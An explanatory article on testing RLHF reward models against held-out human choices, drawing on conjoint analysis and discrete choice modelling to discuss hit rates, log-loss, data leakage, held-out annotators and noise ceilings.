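# Testing reward models on held-out human choices, with methods from conjoint analysis

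## What is a reward model, and what is a holdout task?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's response to it and returns a single numerical score, meant to express how much people would prefer that response. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the network on these choices until the chosen responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The developers then rely on the network's scores for responses that no person has judged.

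Market researchers have done something similar since the early 1970s with conjoint analysis, a survey method in which respondents rate whole products or choose among them, and a statistical model estimates from their answers how much they value each feature. Researchers in transport and health use discrete choice models, which give the probability that a person picks each option from a finite set, such as taking the bus or driving, or having an operation or not. Researchers in all these fields check whether a model predicts choices they didn't use to fit it, and AI developers check reward models in much the same way. A good result can mean that the model has learned what people value, or that it has learned how people answer one particular kind of question.

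### How developers make a reward model

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, annotators compare responses, and the developer trains a reward model on their comparisons. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

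Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model too. They keep the part of the network that turns text into an internal list of numbers and add a small layer that converts the numbers for the end of the response into a single score. Write r_chosen for the score of the response the annotator picked and r_rejected for the score of the other. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over all the comparisons:

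loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and if the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly in step with its lead. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. The comparisons therefore don't show that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

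A reward model's training data can consist of pairs even when annotators did not compare responses two at a time. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs: six for four responses, 36 for nine. Lambert reports that when annotators rate responses on a scale from 1 to 5, developers most often keep only which response did better and discard the size of the difference.

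Developers use a reward model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They also use them for best-of-N sampling, which means sampling several responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

### Conjoint analysis, with a laptop

*Managerial Overview of Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2010) explains the method using a laptop with five attributes: brand, hard drive, battery life, display and price. The possible values of an attribute are called levels. Brand has four levels, and each of the other attributes has three. A partworth is the estimated value that a person places on one level. For one imagined buyer, the Dell brand is worth 20 points, a 750 GB drive 50, a seven-hour battery 5, an 11-inch display 15 and a price of $899 30. The value of the whole laptop is the sum of these partworths, 120 points.

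Conjoint questions force respondents to make trade-offs. If a researcher asked for these numbers directly, respondents could call every feature important. In the older form, the respondent rates one laptop at a time, say from 0 to 100 for likelihood of purchase. In the form most common now, the respondent picks one option from a choice set, perhaps three laptops plus the option of buying none, and repeats this with about eight to fifteen sets. The analyst then estimates the partworths that best fit the answers.

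The levels combine into 324 possible laptops. If partworths add up, a respondent in a rating study needs to see only 18 to 24 well-chosen laptops, and the analyst can calculate the totals for the rest. The reduction is much greater in bigger studies. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with twelve attributes and 186,624 possible cards. A set of 64 cards was enough to produce uncorrelated estimates of every level's separate effect, and each respondent judged only eight of the cards.

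### From values to choice probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so both fields need a model with some noise in it. The usual one is the random-utility model, in which the utility of option A is

U_A = V_A + ε_A

V_A is the systematic part, which is the sum of the partworths for a laptop and the score that a reward model is trained to estimate for a response. The random part, ε_A, covers everything else, such as a passing mood, a slip of attention or a feature that nobody recorded. It also allows for inconsistency, since the same person may answer differently when shown the same pair again, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out. The person picks the option with the highest U.

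To get a probability out of this, one has to assume some shape for the errors. Suppose they are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below e is exp(−exp(−e)). Fix A's error at e for the moment. A beats a rival j if ε_j is below V_A − V_j + e, and the chance of that is exp(−exp(−(V_A − V_j + e))). Since the errors are independent, the chance that A beats all its rivals is the product of such terms. Now average that product over every possible e, giving each value its Gumbel density, exp(−e) · exp(−exp(−e)). With the substitution t = exp(−e), the average turns into the integral of exp(−tS) for t from zero to infinity, where S is the sum of exp(V_j − V_A) over all the options, A included. The integral equals 1/S, and therefore

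P(A) = exp(V_A) / (sum of exp(V_j) over all options j)

This is the logit choice probability. Economists know the model as the conditional logit, after the title of McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). With only two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(V_A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

Replacing V with r gives the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952, which is part of the training loss given above. The match goes beyond notation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the reward-model formula as a binary logit and its loss as maximum-likelihood estimation of a choice model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts its account of RLHF from annotators with a hidden utility plus Gumbel noise. The *Conclusion* of the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human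 Preferences* traces the model back through Luce's 1959 choice axiom to Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement.

*Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) replaces the Gumbel distribution with its mirror image, which has the long tail on the other side. The two models are equivalent for two options, so no number of paired comparisons can show which is right. With more options, their predictions differ even though the preferences are the same, and the difference grows as options are added. The Gumbel assumption therefore matters when a model fitted to pairs is used to predict a choice from five options.

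### Designed products and found text

The formula used for laptops applies unchanged to chatbots, but the options are different. A conjoint analyst chooses the attributes in advance and varies them independently, so that a long battery life appears with a low price as often as with a high one. In shops, laptops with better batteries tend to cost more, so sales figures alone may not show whether a buyer was reacting to the battery or the price. *Experimental Analysis of Choice* (Carson, Louviere and colleagues, 1994) gives the lack of variation in market data as one of the main reasons for running choice experiments.

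The pairs used to train a reward model resemble sales figures more than a conjoint survey, because the two responses differ in length, accuracy, tone, layout and choice of examples all at once. These differences tend to occur together, so the longer answer is often also more thorough and perhaps more polite. The network isn't given a list of attributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judgement as a weighted set of qualities, such as factual accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, but argues that both the qualities and their weights depend on the context, so they can be inferred only once the prompt and the two responses are known.

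More data of the same kind may not separate the bundled attributes. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, if every rejected response in a dataset is obviously bad, a network may learn crude preferences about refusals or formatting and nothing about subtle truthfulness. It would still predict those choices very well.

### Holdout tasks and two ways to score them

A holdout task is a choice that researchers collect from people but don't use to fit the model, so that they can check the model's prediction against it. Sawtooth Software, which makes programs for conjoint studies, gives an example in *Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Analysis Studies*. The respondent chooses between a Visa card with no annual fee and 15 per cent interest, a MasterCard with a 30-dollar fee and 12 per cent, and a Discover card with a 60-dollar fee and 9 per cent. The cards also differ in their credit lines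 and flier programmes. The analyst adds up each respondent's partworths for the three cards and checks whether the respondent chose the card with the highest total. In conjoint work, these tasks are typically the same for every participant, according to *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025), a paper on software for analysing them.

The hit rate is the share of holdout tasks in which the person chose the option with the highest score. Guessing gives a hit rate of one third on the credit-card tasks and one half on pairs. For pairs of responses, machine-learning researchers call the hit rate accuracy. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy this way and counts a tie as half a hit.

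Log-loss uses the predicted probabilities as well as their order. It is the average, over tasks, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. A lower value is better. For pairs, it is the training loss computed on choices not used in training.

Take three held-out pairs with invented scores:

| Pair | Score of the chosen response | Score of the rejected response | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Hit | Log-loss |
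|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | yes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.55 | yes | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.27 | no | 1.31 |

In the first pair the score difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability of the human choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82. The hit rate is two out of three, or 67 per cent. The log-loss is (0.20 + 0.60 + 1.31) / 3, or 0.70. A model that gave every response the same score would put each probability at 0.5 and get a slightly better log-loss of 0.69. This reward model therefore beats chance on hit rate but not on log-loss, because it gave a fairly high probability to the wrong response in the third pair. Halving all its scores would not change the hit rate but would lower the log-loss to 0.67, since log-loss also depends on scale, the size of utility differences relative to random error.

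Both measures can be used in quite different tests, depending on where the held-out choices come from. Holdout validity, which marketing papers tend to call internal validity, is how well a model predicts held-out choices that people made in the same format and setting as the training choices. The credit-card task comes close to testing this, and Sawtooth Software says such tasks give only a "proximal indication of validity". The common test of reward models also measures holdout validity when its pairs come from the same collection as the training data. According to *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), researchers have usually evaluated reward models on a fixed test set of pairs, without breaking down which dimensions of preference the model captures.

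External validity is success in predicting choices outside the elicitation task, above all choices with real consequences. In their 1994 paper, which came out of a workshop, Carson and colleagues define it as evidence that the choice process and the utilities found in an experiment are also the ones at work in the real market. They list four tests:

- forecast the choice of a new product and follow it over time
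- carry the estimates to another place or period
- predict what a separate but comparable group of people really buys
- show that utilities estimated from market choices equal those from the experiment, apart from sampling error and multiplication by a positive constant

They regard the first as the most rigorous and judged the evidence at the time encouraging but incomplete. A comparable test for a reward model might be based on which answers users later act on.

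### Two ways to pass

Suppose that an annotator's choice between two responses depends on how much she values each, v, and on a habit that the side-by-side comparison brings out, h, such as favouring the answer that sounds more confident. Preference labels are judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In this example, the probability that she picks A depends on (v_A − v_B) + (h_A − h_B), and her comparisons reveal only the sum. If the researcher holds out a tenth of her comparisons, the same habit affects those too.

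A reward model can therefore do well on the held-out pairs for two reasons. One is preference recovery, where the model has learned what people value, so its predictions stay accurate when the format, setting or options change. The other is format fitting, where the model has learned regularities in how people answer one kind of question, and these do not carry over to other kinds. Most reward models presumably do some of both.

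The choice of which responses to show people can affect a reward model's scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if people's preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution the responses came from. Two teams could question the same people, with unlimited data, and still get different scores because they showed different responses.

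Razin and colleagues found a related split between two nearly identical types of reward model. Both types used the same six language models, the same data and the same loss. One type computes its score with an added layer, as described above, and the other uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to the words of the response. The second type relied more on the particular words, and it tended to rank responses less accurately once the researchers had paraphrased or translated them. On mathematics and code, which were also new to both types, it did as well or better, so which type looked better depended on what the test changed. The researchers changed the text but not the form of the question, so this result is related to format fitting but is not an example of it.

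The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. If that is right, there may be no single true score v to recover. Preference recovery does not require one, because it is the degree to which predictions hold up when the format, the setting or the options change. A held-out pair from the training collection contains different responses, but people were asked to compare them in the same way.

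## Which choices, and whose, should be held out?

Held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs usually come from the same annotators and period, and their responses were written by the same AI systems. Researchers can change any of these, and the mistakes the test can expose depend on which they change.

| What is new in the test | A mistake it can expose | A mistake it would miss |
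|---|---|---|
| Tasks, for the same people | The model has memorised the answers to particular tasks | The model has fitted tastes peculiar to these people |
| People, for the same tasks | The model has fitted tastes peculiar to the first group | The model is wrong about options that none of the tasks contain |
| People and tasks | The model has fitted particular people or particular tasks | The model has learned a habit that the question format brings out in everyone |
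| The date | Tastes or circumstances have changed since the training choices | The model has learned a habit that has stayed the same |
| Prompts | The model has memorised which responses won on the old prompts | The model relies on the style of the AI systems that wrote the responses |
| The AI systems that write the responses | The model recognises particular systems by their style | The model has fitted the annotators, if the same ones judge the new responses |

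A test could combine all six changes and still use the same question format. If nearly everyone habitually favours the more confident answer, that habit will also affect choices made by new people, on new prompts and next year. These holdouts can therefore rule out several explanations other than preference recovery, but not format fitting.

Transport researchers divide the tests differently. In the lecture slides *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling*, Parady (2020) calls a model reproducible if it stays accurate in a new sample from the same population, and transferable if it stays accurate in a different but related population or in data collected by another method. He calls a test of transferability "external validation". This term is looser than external validity in the marketing sense, because a hypothetical survey repeated in another city would count even though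 nobody had bought anything.

Most published choice models in transport have had none of these tests. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, examined 226 articles from 2014 to 2018. Of these, 92 per cent reported goodness-of-fit statistics, which describe how closely a model matches the data used to fit it, and 64.6 per cent drew some inference relevant to policy. Only 18.1 per cent, about 41 articles, reported any measure of validation. In his slides, Parady argues that validation matters even to researchers who want to understand travel behaviour rather than forecast it, because overfitting casts doubt on a model's coefficients as well as its forecasts, and because academics in the field seldom find out whether their policy advice worked. He points to machine learning, where testing on held-out data is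 the norm, as the example to follow. AI developers already test this way, but they still have to decide which data to hold out.

### New questions for the same respondents

The easiest holdout to add to a conjoint study is a few extra questions for each respondent. In a typical arrangement, described by Chrzan (2015) in *How Many Holdout Tasks for Model Validation?*, each respondent answers twelve questions for fitting the model and three more for testing it. Chrzan calls these in-sample holdouts because the same people provide the answers used for fitting. Out-of-sample holdouts use different people and different questions. The term "in-sample" can mislead machine learning readers, who normally use it for the training data themselves.

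Testing a model on extra questions for the same people catches one kind of overfitting. If a respondent clicked on the wrong laptop and the model fitted that click, it will predict her other answers less well, because she is unlikely to repeat the slip. The test doesn't catch overfitting to a mistake that a respondent makes consistently. Suppose she misread "credit line" as a debt she would owe and avoided large ones throughout the survey. A model with partworths just for her will learn this and predict her held-out choices better than a model that ignores it, but her misreading doesn't help predict the choices of customers who never took the survey.

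Terry Elrod, a marketing scholar, made this objection at Sawtooth Software's conference in 2001, arguing that testing on the same respondents favours methods that exaggerate the differences between people. He recommended fitting the model four times, each time leaving out a different quarter of the respondents and predicting their choices. He also recommended scoring models by the likelihood of the held-out choices, which carries the same information as log-loss, rather than by hit rate.

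Practitioners have mostly accepted the principle of testing on new respondents but worried about the cost. Orme (2014), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, agrees that this is the most rigorous test but says that few commercial studies can afford to double their sample for it. His compromise gives each of 600 respondents nine tasks for fitting the model and three for testing it. The respondents are split into four blocks of 150, and each block gets different test tasks, for a total of twelve. The analyst fits the model to the nine fitting tasks from all 600 people, then predicts what share of each block will choose each option in its three test tasks. Afterwards, the analyst adds the test answers to the data for the final model, so the client gets use out of all the data it paid for.

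Orme admits that the 150 people in each block also helped to fit the model. He suggests that an analyst worried about this fit the model to 450 people and predict the other 150, four times, once for each block. This is close to what Elrod had proposed, and it weakens the objection about cost, because everyone's choices are used for both fitting and testing and the extra expense is mostly computing.

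Chrzan thinks the choice should depend on what one wants to generalise to. He simulated 620 respondents from the estimated partworths of real ones and added two effects to their tastes: an extra liking for the largest memory and another for one combination of memory and size. He then checked whether a model that included these effects predicted held-out tasks better than one that left them out. When the effects were large, it did so for about 68 per cent of the tasks, and the proportion was similar for old and new respondents. Both kinds of holdout can thus help an analyst choose the form of a model. But Chrzan made the effects identical for every respondent, so his experiment provides little evidence about the case that concerned Elrod, where one method is better than another at fitting individuals.

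Testing on new respondents does not fix every fault of a survey. Many conjoint designs avoid repeating a level within a task, so if there are four tablets on the screen, only one is an Apple. A respondent who insists on Apple always picks it. Orme points out that a model can predict her held-out choices from that preference alone, yet may fail in a real shop with several Apple tablets at different prices. The problem would remain if new people answered tasks with the same design. Orme's remedy is to include several options of the same brand in the held-out tasks. A set of reward-model pairs could have the same weakness if one answer in each pair follows the instructions and the other ignores them, because the reward model would never have to choose between two answers that both follow the instructions.

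### Shares and individuals

Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer response B. A pooled model, which uses one set of values for everybody, can match this split exactly by giving A a probability of 0.6. But its best prediction for each person is A, which is wrong for 40 of them.

A model of individuals can also produce the same totals while getting many people wrong. If it wrongly assigns 20 of the A group to B and 20 of the B group to A, the errors cancel. Its predicted share is still 60 per cent, although it is also wrong about 40 people. An accurate forecast of shares is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts individuals' choices correctly.

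Whether it matters more to predict shares or individual choices depends on the purpose. A manufacturer deciding how many units to make needs to predict shares, while a service recommending a film needs to predict each person's choice. The same distinction arises in polling. *Validating MRP models*, about a method for turning unrepresentative samples into estimates for a population, says that such models predict individuals only as a step towards accurate population summaries. Conjointly's *What are holdout choice sets and holdout respondents?*, a guide to the company's conjoint software, reports the hit rate for individuals and the mean absolute error for shares, which is the average gap between predicted and observed shares in percentage points. The pooled model above would have a mean absolute error of zero and a hit rate of 60 per cent.

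A standard reward model is a pooled model, since it gives a response the same score whoever is asking. To match the 60–40 division, it has to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The small size of this gap reflects the minority's preference, but that information is lost when a developer uses the scores to select responses. Best-of-N sampling would choose A over B every time, for all 100 people. An assistant can therefore give 40 people the answer they like less even when the reward model predicts the division of opinion perfectly.

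### How hierarchical Bayes estimates one person's values

A dozen choices per person are too few to estimate twenty partworths, so fitting a separate model to each person doesn't work. For choice-based studies, this long left only pooled models, which assume that everyone in a group has identical partworths, according to *TCA/HB Compared to CBC/HB for Predicting Choices*. Hierarchical Bayes made individual estimates possible by also drawing on other respondents' choices.

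The method has two levels. At the lower level, each person has her own partworths and chooses according to the logit formula. At the upper level, those partworths are draws from a population distribution, usually a bell-shaped one with an unknown average and spread. The computer starts with initial values for the partworths, the average and the spread. It then adjusts each person's partworths to fit both her choices and the current population distribution, and updates the average and spread to fit the new partworths. It repeats these two steps thousands of times and averages the later rounds to get the estimates.

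The result for any one person is a compromise. In a simplified version with a single partworth,

estimate = w × (value her own choices suggest) + (1 − w) × (population average)

where w = (variance between people) / (variance between people + error variance of her own value)

Suppose a respondent's choices suggest that a longer battery life is worth 3 points to her, while the population average is 1. The variance between people is 1, and the error variance of her own value is 4 because she answered only a few questions. Then w, the weight on her own value, is 0.2, and the estimate is 1.4. If she had answered enough questions to bring the error variance down to 0.25, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 2.6. The estimate for someone with unusual preferences is therefore close to the average when she has answered few questions, and moves away from it only if she keeps making unusual choices as she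 answers more.

Sawtooth Software's *With HB, the Goal Is NOT to Maximize Individual-Level Fit (RLH)* (2018) defends this pull towards the average. A method that fits each person's choices as closely as possible might predict her next ones poorly. Elrod's objection applies here because hierarchical Bayes reduces the estimated differences between people, so tests on the same respondents can understate its advantage over methods that don't.

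### Better fit, and no better forecast for strangers

Once a model knows how tastes vary, one might expect it to forecast new people better as well. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Return to the 100 people and let them make repeated choices, with some noise. The 60 pick A-type responses nine times in ten, and the 40 do so one time in ten. For a stranger, a model that knows about both groups predicts

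P(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A pooled model fitted to the same data also predicts 0.58. The two models' predictions differ only for several choices by the same person. The pooled model gives three A's in a row a probability of 0.58³, or 0.20, while the two-group model gives it 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.1³, or 0.44. People do repeat their choices, so the two-group model fits the whole dataset much better. If someone has chosen A three times, her choices almost certainly identify her group under this model, and the predicted probability that she chooses A next is 0.90.

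Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, make this argument in general form and test it on two datasets. One contains 11,346 GPS-recorded trips by 400 people, who chose among six ways to travel. In the other, 2,147 people in the UK each answered six survey questions about hypothetical Covid vaccines. The researchers held out every choice made by a fifth of the people. For everyone else, they held out only the last choice and fitted the models to the rest. They could then compare predictions for new people with predictions of a new choice by people whose earlier choices had been used to fit the models.

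The comparison covered three families of model. The simplest, the plain logit, had no random differences between people. Latent class models sorted people into three groups, each with its own values, and mixed logit models let values vary continuously, as hierarchical Bayes does. On the travel data, the mixed logit fitted far better than the plain logit, with a log-likelihood of −2,605 against −3,789 (closer to zero is better). But for new travellers, the plain logit gave the highest average probability to what people actually chose, and the mixed logit gave the lowest. The simplest models also did best on new people in the vaccine survey.

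For people already in the training data, the flexible models could use each person's earlier choices to estimate where that person stood in the population. This let them predict the held-out choice much better than the simple models in both datasets. The advantage disappeared when the earlier choices were not used.

However, the average probability given to the chosen option rewards overconfidence. If 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 averages 0.52. A model that gives A a probability of 1 averages 0.60, although it overstates A's share by 40 percentage points. The second model's log-loss would be infinite, because it gives no probability to an option that 40 people chose. Some of the plain logit's lead among new people may therefore come from more extreme probabilities.

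The results for shares are also more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. On new respondents in the vaccine survey, the models without random differences had the largest errors in predicted shares. The argument that a model can't identify a new respondent's individual preferences is well supported, but whether modelling differences between people improves forecasts of totals depends on the case.

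Sales data give a harder test. Sawtooth Software (1999) counted four presentations at its conference that year that used actual sales to validate conjoint models. One of them, by Orme and Michael Heft, argued that capturing differences between people improved the predictions. Martin Natter and Markus Feurstein reached a different conclusion in 2002, when they compared four commercial pricing studies, covering 43 products, with about two years of weekly scanner data from shops. Hierarchical Bayes and latent class models predicted held-out survey choices better than a pooled model, which ignores differences between respondents, but predicted market shares only about as well.

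This also affects how to interpret a drop in accuracy on new people. When Conjointly tests on held-out questions, it uses each respondent's own coefficients. New respondents have none, so the software uses the population average instead. The company warns that scores are usually lower in this case, which doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong. Comparing the two scores changes both the people and the kind of model. A fairer check for overfitting would use the average coefficients on both groups.

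### How a random split leaks

The usual test of a reward model holds out a random part of one dataset. This works well if the comparisons are independent, but they often share prompts, annotators and the AI systems that wrote the responses, so information leaks from the training data into the test.

The leak is clearest in rankings. Suppose one ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, and one pair goes into the test while the other 35 go into training. Unless the two test responses were adjacent in the ranking, some third response lies between them, and the training pairs show that it lost to the better one and beat the worse one. The answer therefore follows by logic for 28 of the 36 possible test pairs. A network that had memorised the training pairs, and guessed on the remaining eight, would be right 89 per cent of the time on average without having learned anything about other prompts.

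Real networks don't memorise so neatly, especially if they see each pair only once, but OpenAI's researchers ran into a related problem with InstructGPT. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together during training. They also split the prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

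Leakage through annotators resembles Elrod's problem. If a few people supply most of the judgements, a random split puts those same people in the test set, so a reward model can score well by learning their preferences. It can do this without a record of who made each judgement, because those people's preferences shape the average.

A reward model can also learn to recognise which AI system wrote a response. If a dataset always pairs a strong system with a weak one, and annotators prefer the strong system 80 per cent of the time, a reward model that has learned only to recognise the strong system's phrasing will be 80 per cent accurate on a random holdout. It will do no better than chance on two responses from a system released the following year. The same thing can happen during reinforcement learning, because the assistant being trained gradually stops writing like the systems in the dataset.

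Survey statisticians handle related data by keeping clusters whole. *Survey Statistics* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, describes a form of cross-validation that puts every member of a sampling cluster on the same side of the split. Reward-model data are harder to divide because the clusters cross, with each annotator judging many prompts. Suppose that annotators are spread evenly over the prompts, and a developer holds out a fifth of each. The comparisons then fall into four parts:

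| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Training annotators** | 64% | 16% |
| **New annotators** | 16% | 4% |

Only the 64 per cent is available for training. The rest allows three separate tests, and comparing their results shows whether accuracy falls because of the people, the prompts or both. A random split would leave more data for training, but it would give a single score that couldn't distinguish these causes.

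### Held-out annotators and personal reward models

In 2022, OpenAI tested how well InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had not been trained on. It divided its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this so that each group was held out once. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices correctly for labellers in the training groups and 69.6 per cent for those held out.

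That is reassuring only about people like the labellers OpenAI had hired. The company had screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers, and they all worked from the same instructions. Leaving out a fifth of them doesn't test how well the model would predict the choices of people in another country, or of users who had never seen the instructions.

A small drop also has more than one explanation. One is underfitting, where a model has failed to learn patterns in its own data. An underfitted model does poorly on old and new data alike, so the gap can be small. Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, observes that choice modellers have many general methods for detecting overfitting but few for detecting underfitting. A reward model that ignores everything on which people differ will transfer easily from one group of annotators to the next. Its accuracy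 may still be low for both groups, and disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a pooled model could be.

Personalised reward models are designed to learn those differences. In 2025, André Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one that works much like conjoint analysis. A network learns a set of features that all users share, and each person's score for a response is a weighted sum of those features. For a new user, the system keeps the features and estimates only the weights, using a small number of that user's comparisons. The researchers' tests included people whose preferences the training data did not reflect. Their model clearly beat the alternatives when the data contained a lot of disagreement, and roughly matched them otherwise.

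The results from choice modelling suggest how to test such a system. Held-out comparisons from users in the training data would show how well it predicts those users' choices, but not how well it predicts anyone else's. With no comparisons from a new user, it can do little better than a pooled model, as Hess and van Cranenburgh found for new travellers. A more useful test would give it a few comparisons from each new user and measure accuracy on that user's later choices as the number of comparisons grows. The later choices should involve different prompts from the initial comparisons, because accuracy on repeated prompts may not reflect what the system has learned about the user.

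## How high could a perfect model score?

A reward model that correctly predicts 75 per cent of held-out choices may be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how predictable the choices are. People disagree, and the same person may choose differently when shown the same pair again. The noise ceiling is the highest score any model could reach given this variation.

### Why agreement between annotators is not the ceiling

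Suppose that each annotator who sees a certain pair chooses response A with probability p, independently of the others. A model can't know which annotators will go against the trend, so it does best by always predicting the more popular response. Its expected accuracy is then max(p, 1 − p). Two annotators agree if both choose A or both choose B, and the probability of this is

p² + (1 − p)²

If 80 per cent of annotators prefer one of two responses, the best model always picks that response and matches a randomly chosen annotator 80 per cent of the time. A second annotator, who sometimes picks the less popular response, would match the first only 68 per cent of the time (a 0.64 chance that both pick the popular response, plus a 0.04 chance that both pick the other).

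The ceiling also depends on what the tester counts as the right answer:

| What the model has to predict | Calculation for p = 0.8 | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 0.8 | 80% |
| The majority choice of three annotators | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 89.6% |
| The choice of three annotators, on pairs where all three agree | 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) | 98.5% |

The same model gets all three scores by predicting A every time. Log-loss also has a limit above zero. On single choices, a perfect model would give A a probability of 0.8 and have an average log-loss of 0.50.

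Real pairs range from obvious to very close, so p varies. Let d be the distance between p and one half. On any one pair, the ceiling is 1/2 + d and the agreement rate is 1/2 + 2d². Since d is never more than 1/2, 2d² is never more than d, and the agreement rate can't exceed the ceiling. It is the lowest value the ceiling could have. For an average agreement rate of a, the highest value is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

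An agreement rate of 68 per cent is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68 to 80 per cent. The ceiling is 80 per cent if p is 0.8 for every pair. It is 68 per cent if annotators are unanimous on 36 per cent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

Many machine-learning researchers have nevertheless treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this idea in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, using simulated annotators who all followed the same probabilities. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these noisy labels and measured F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The model scored 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. Earlier researchers had found 20 real systems that did better than their annotators' agreement rate. But in further simulations,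 a model could fall below the agreement rate if it lacked information that the annotators used. Apart from sampling error, then, a reward model that scores below the agreement rate must have room to improve, and one that scores above it may still have room.

The share of annotators who back the more popular response overestimates the ceiling when there are few annotators. With three, the share is always at least two thirds. If all three chose by tossing a coin, they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and the average share would be 75 per cent, although no model could do better than 50 per cent. For emotion labels, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that the estimated human ceiling changes substantially with the statistical method.

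### Filtering by agreement

Developers often filter out items on which annotators disagree, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Filtering a test set this way raises scores without improving the model. Suppose that each annotator picks the more popular response with probability 0.95 on half of the pairs (the clear ones) and 0.6 on the other half (the close ones). Three annotators will be unanimous on 86 per cent of the clear pairs but on only 28 per cent of the close ones. If the tester keeps only the unanimous pairs, clear pairs will make up three quarters of the test, and the best possible accuracy will rise from 77.5 to 94 per cent.

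Filtering is useful because cleaner labels make it easier to tell two models apart with a small test. But it also leaves few close pairs in the test. A reward model in use probably has to score many close pairs, since in best-of-N sampling all the candidate responses come from the same AI system.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the answers as well as the score. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A tester who treats inconsistency as random error would miss this, because random errors should roughly cancel out.

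### Asking the same person twice

Conjoint researchers measure consistency by giving a respondent the same holdout task twice. Orme recommends changing the order of the options the second time, so that someone who always clicks on the first one doesn't appear perfectly reliable. If respondents repeat only half of their own choices, he suggests, models that predict only half of the holdout choices may be "doing about as well as they possibly could".

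Using the rate at which respondents repeat their choices as the ceiling is too generous to the model, because a perfect model can score higher than that. Suppose there are three options, and each respondent picks her favourite two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. She will repeat her choice 50 per cent of the time (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36), but a perfect model would predict it 67 per cent of the time by always predicting her favourite. With three options, a repeat rate of 50 per cent is compatible with any ceiling from 50 to 67 per cent.

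Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured how often people repeated their choices in new runs of eight published political science studies. Respondents chose between two profiles, such as political candidates, in five tasks, then saw the first task again with the profiles' positions swapped. They made the same choice 77 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 73.0 to 80.7 per cent across the studies. These figures would overstate respondents' consistency if they had remembered their first answers, but none of the 9,472 people in the researchers' surveys reported noticing a repeat. In a separate survey that repeated the tasks about a week later, the rate was 79.5 per cent.

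The researchers assume that each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ. The chance that someone gives the same answer twice is then 1 − 2τ(1 − τ), which is the agreement formula with p = 1 − τ. If the repeat rate is 75 per cent, about 15 per cent of answers are wrong and the ceiling is about 85 per cent. At the average repeat rate of 77 per cent, the ceiling would be 87 per cent. The ceiling could be lower if some people are certain about a given pair while others guess. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability hardly depended on which profiles they showed, but an average over respondents can't rule out such a mixture.

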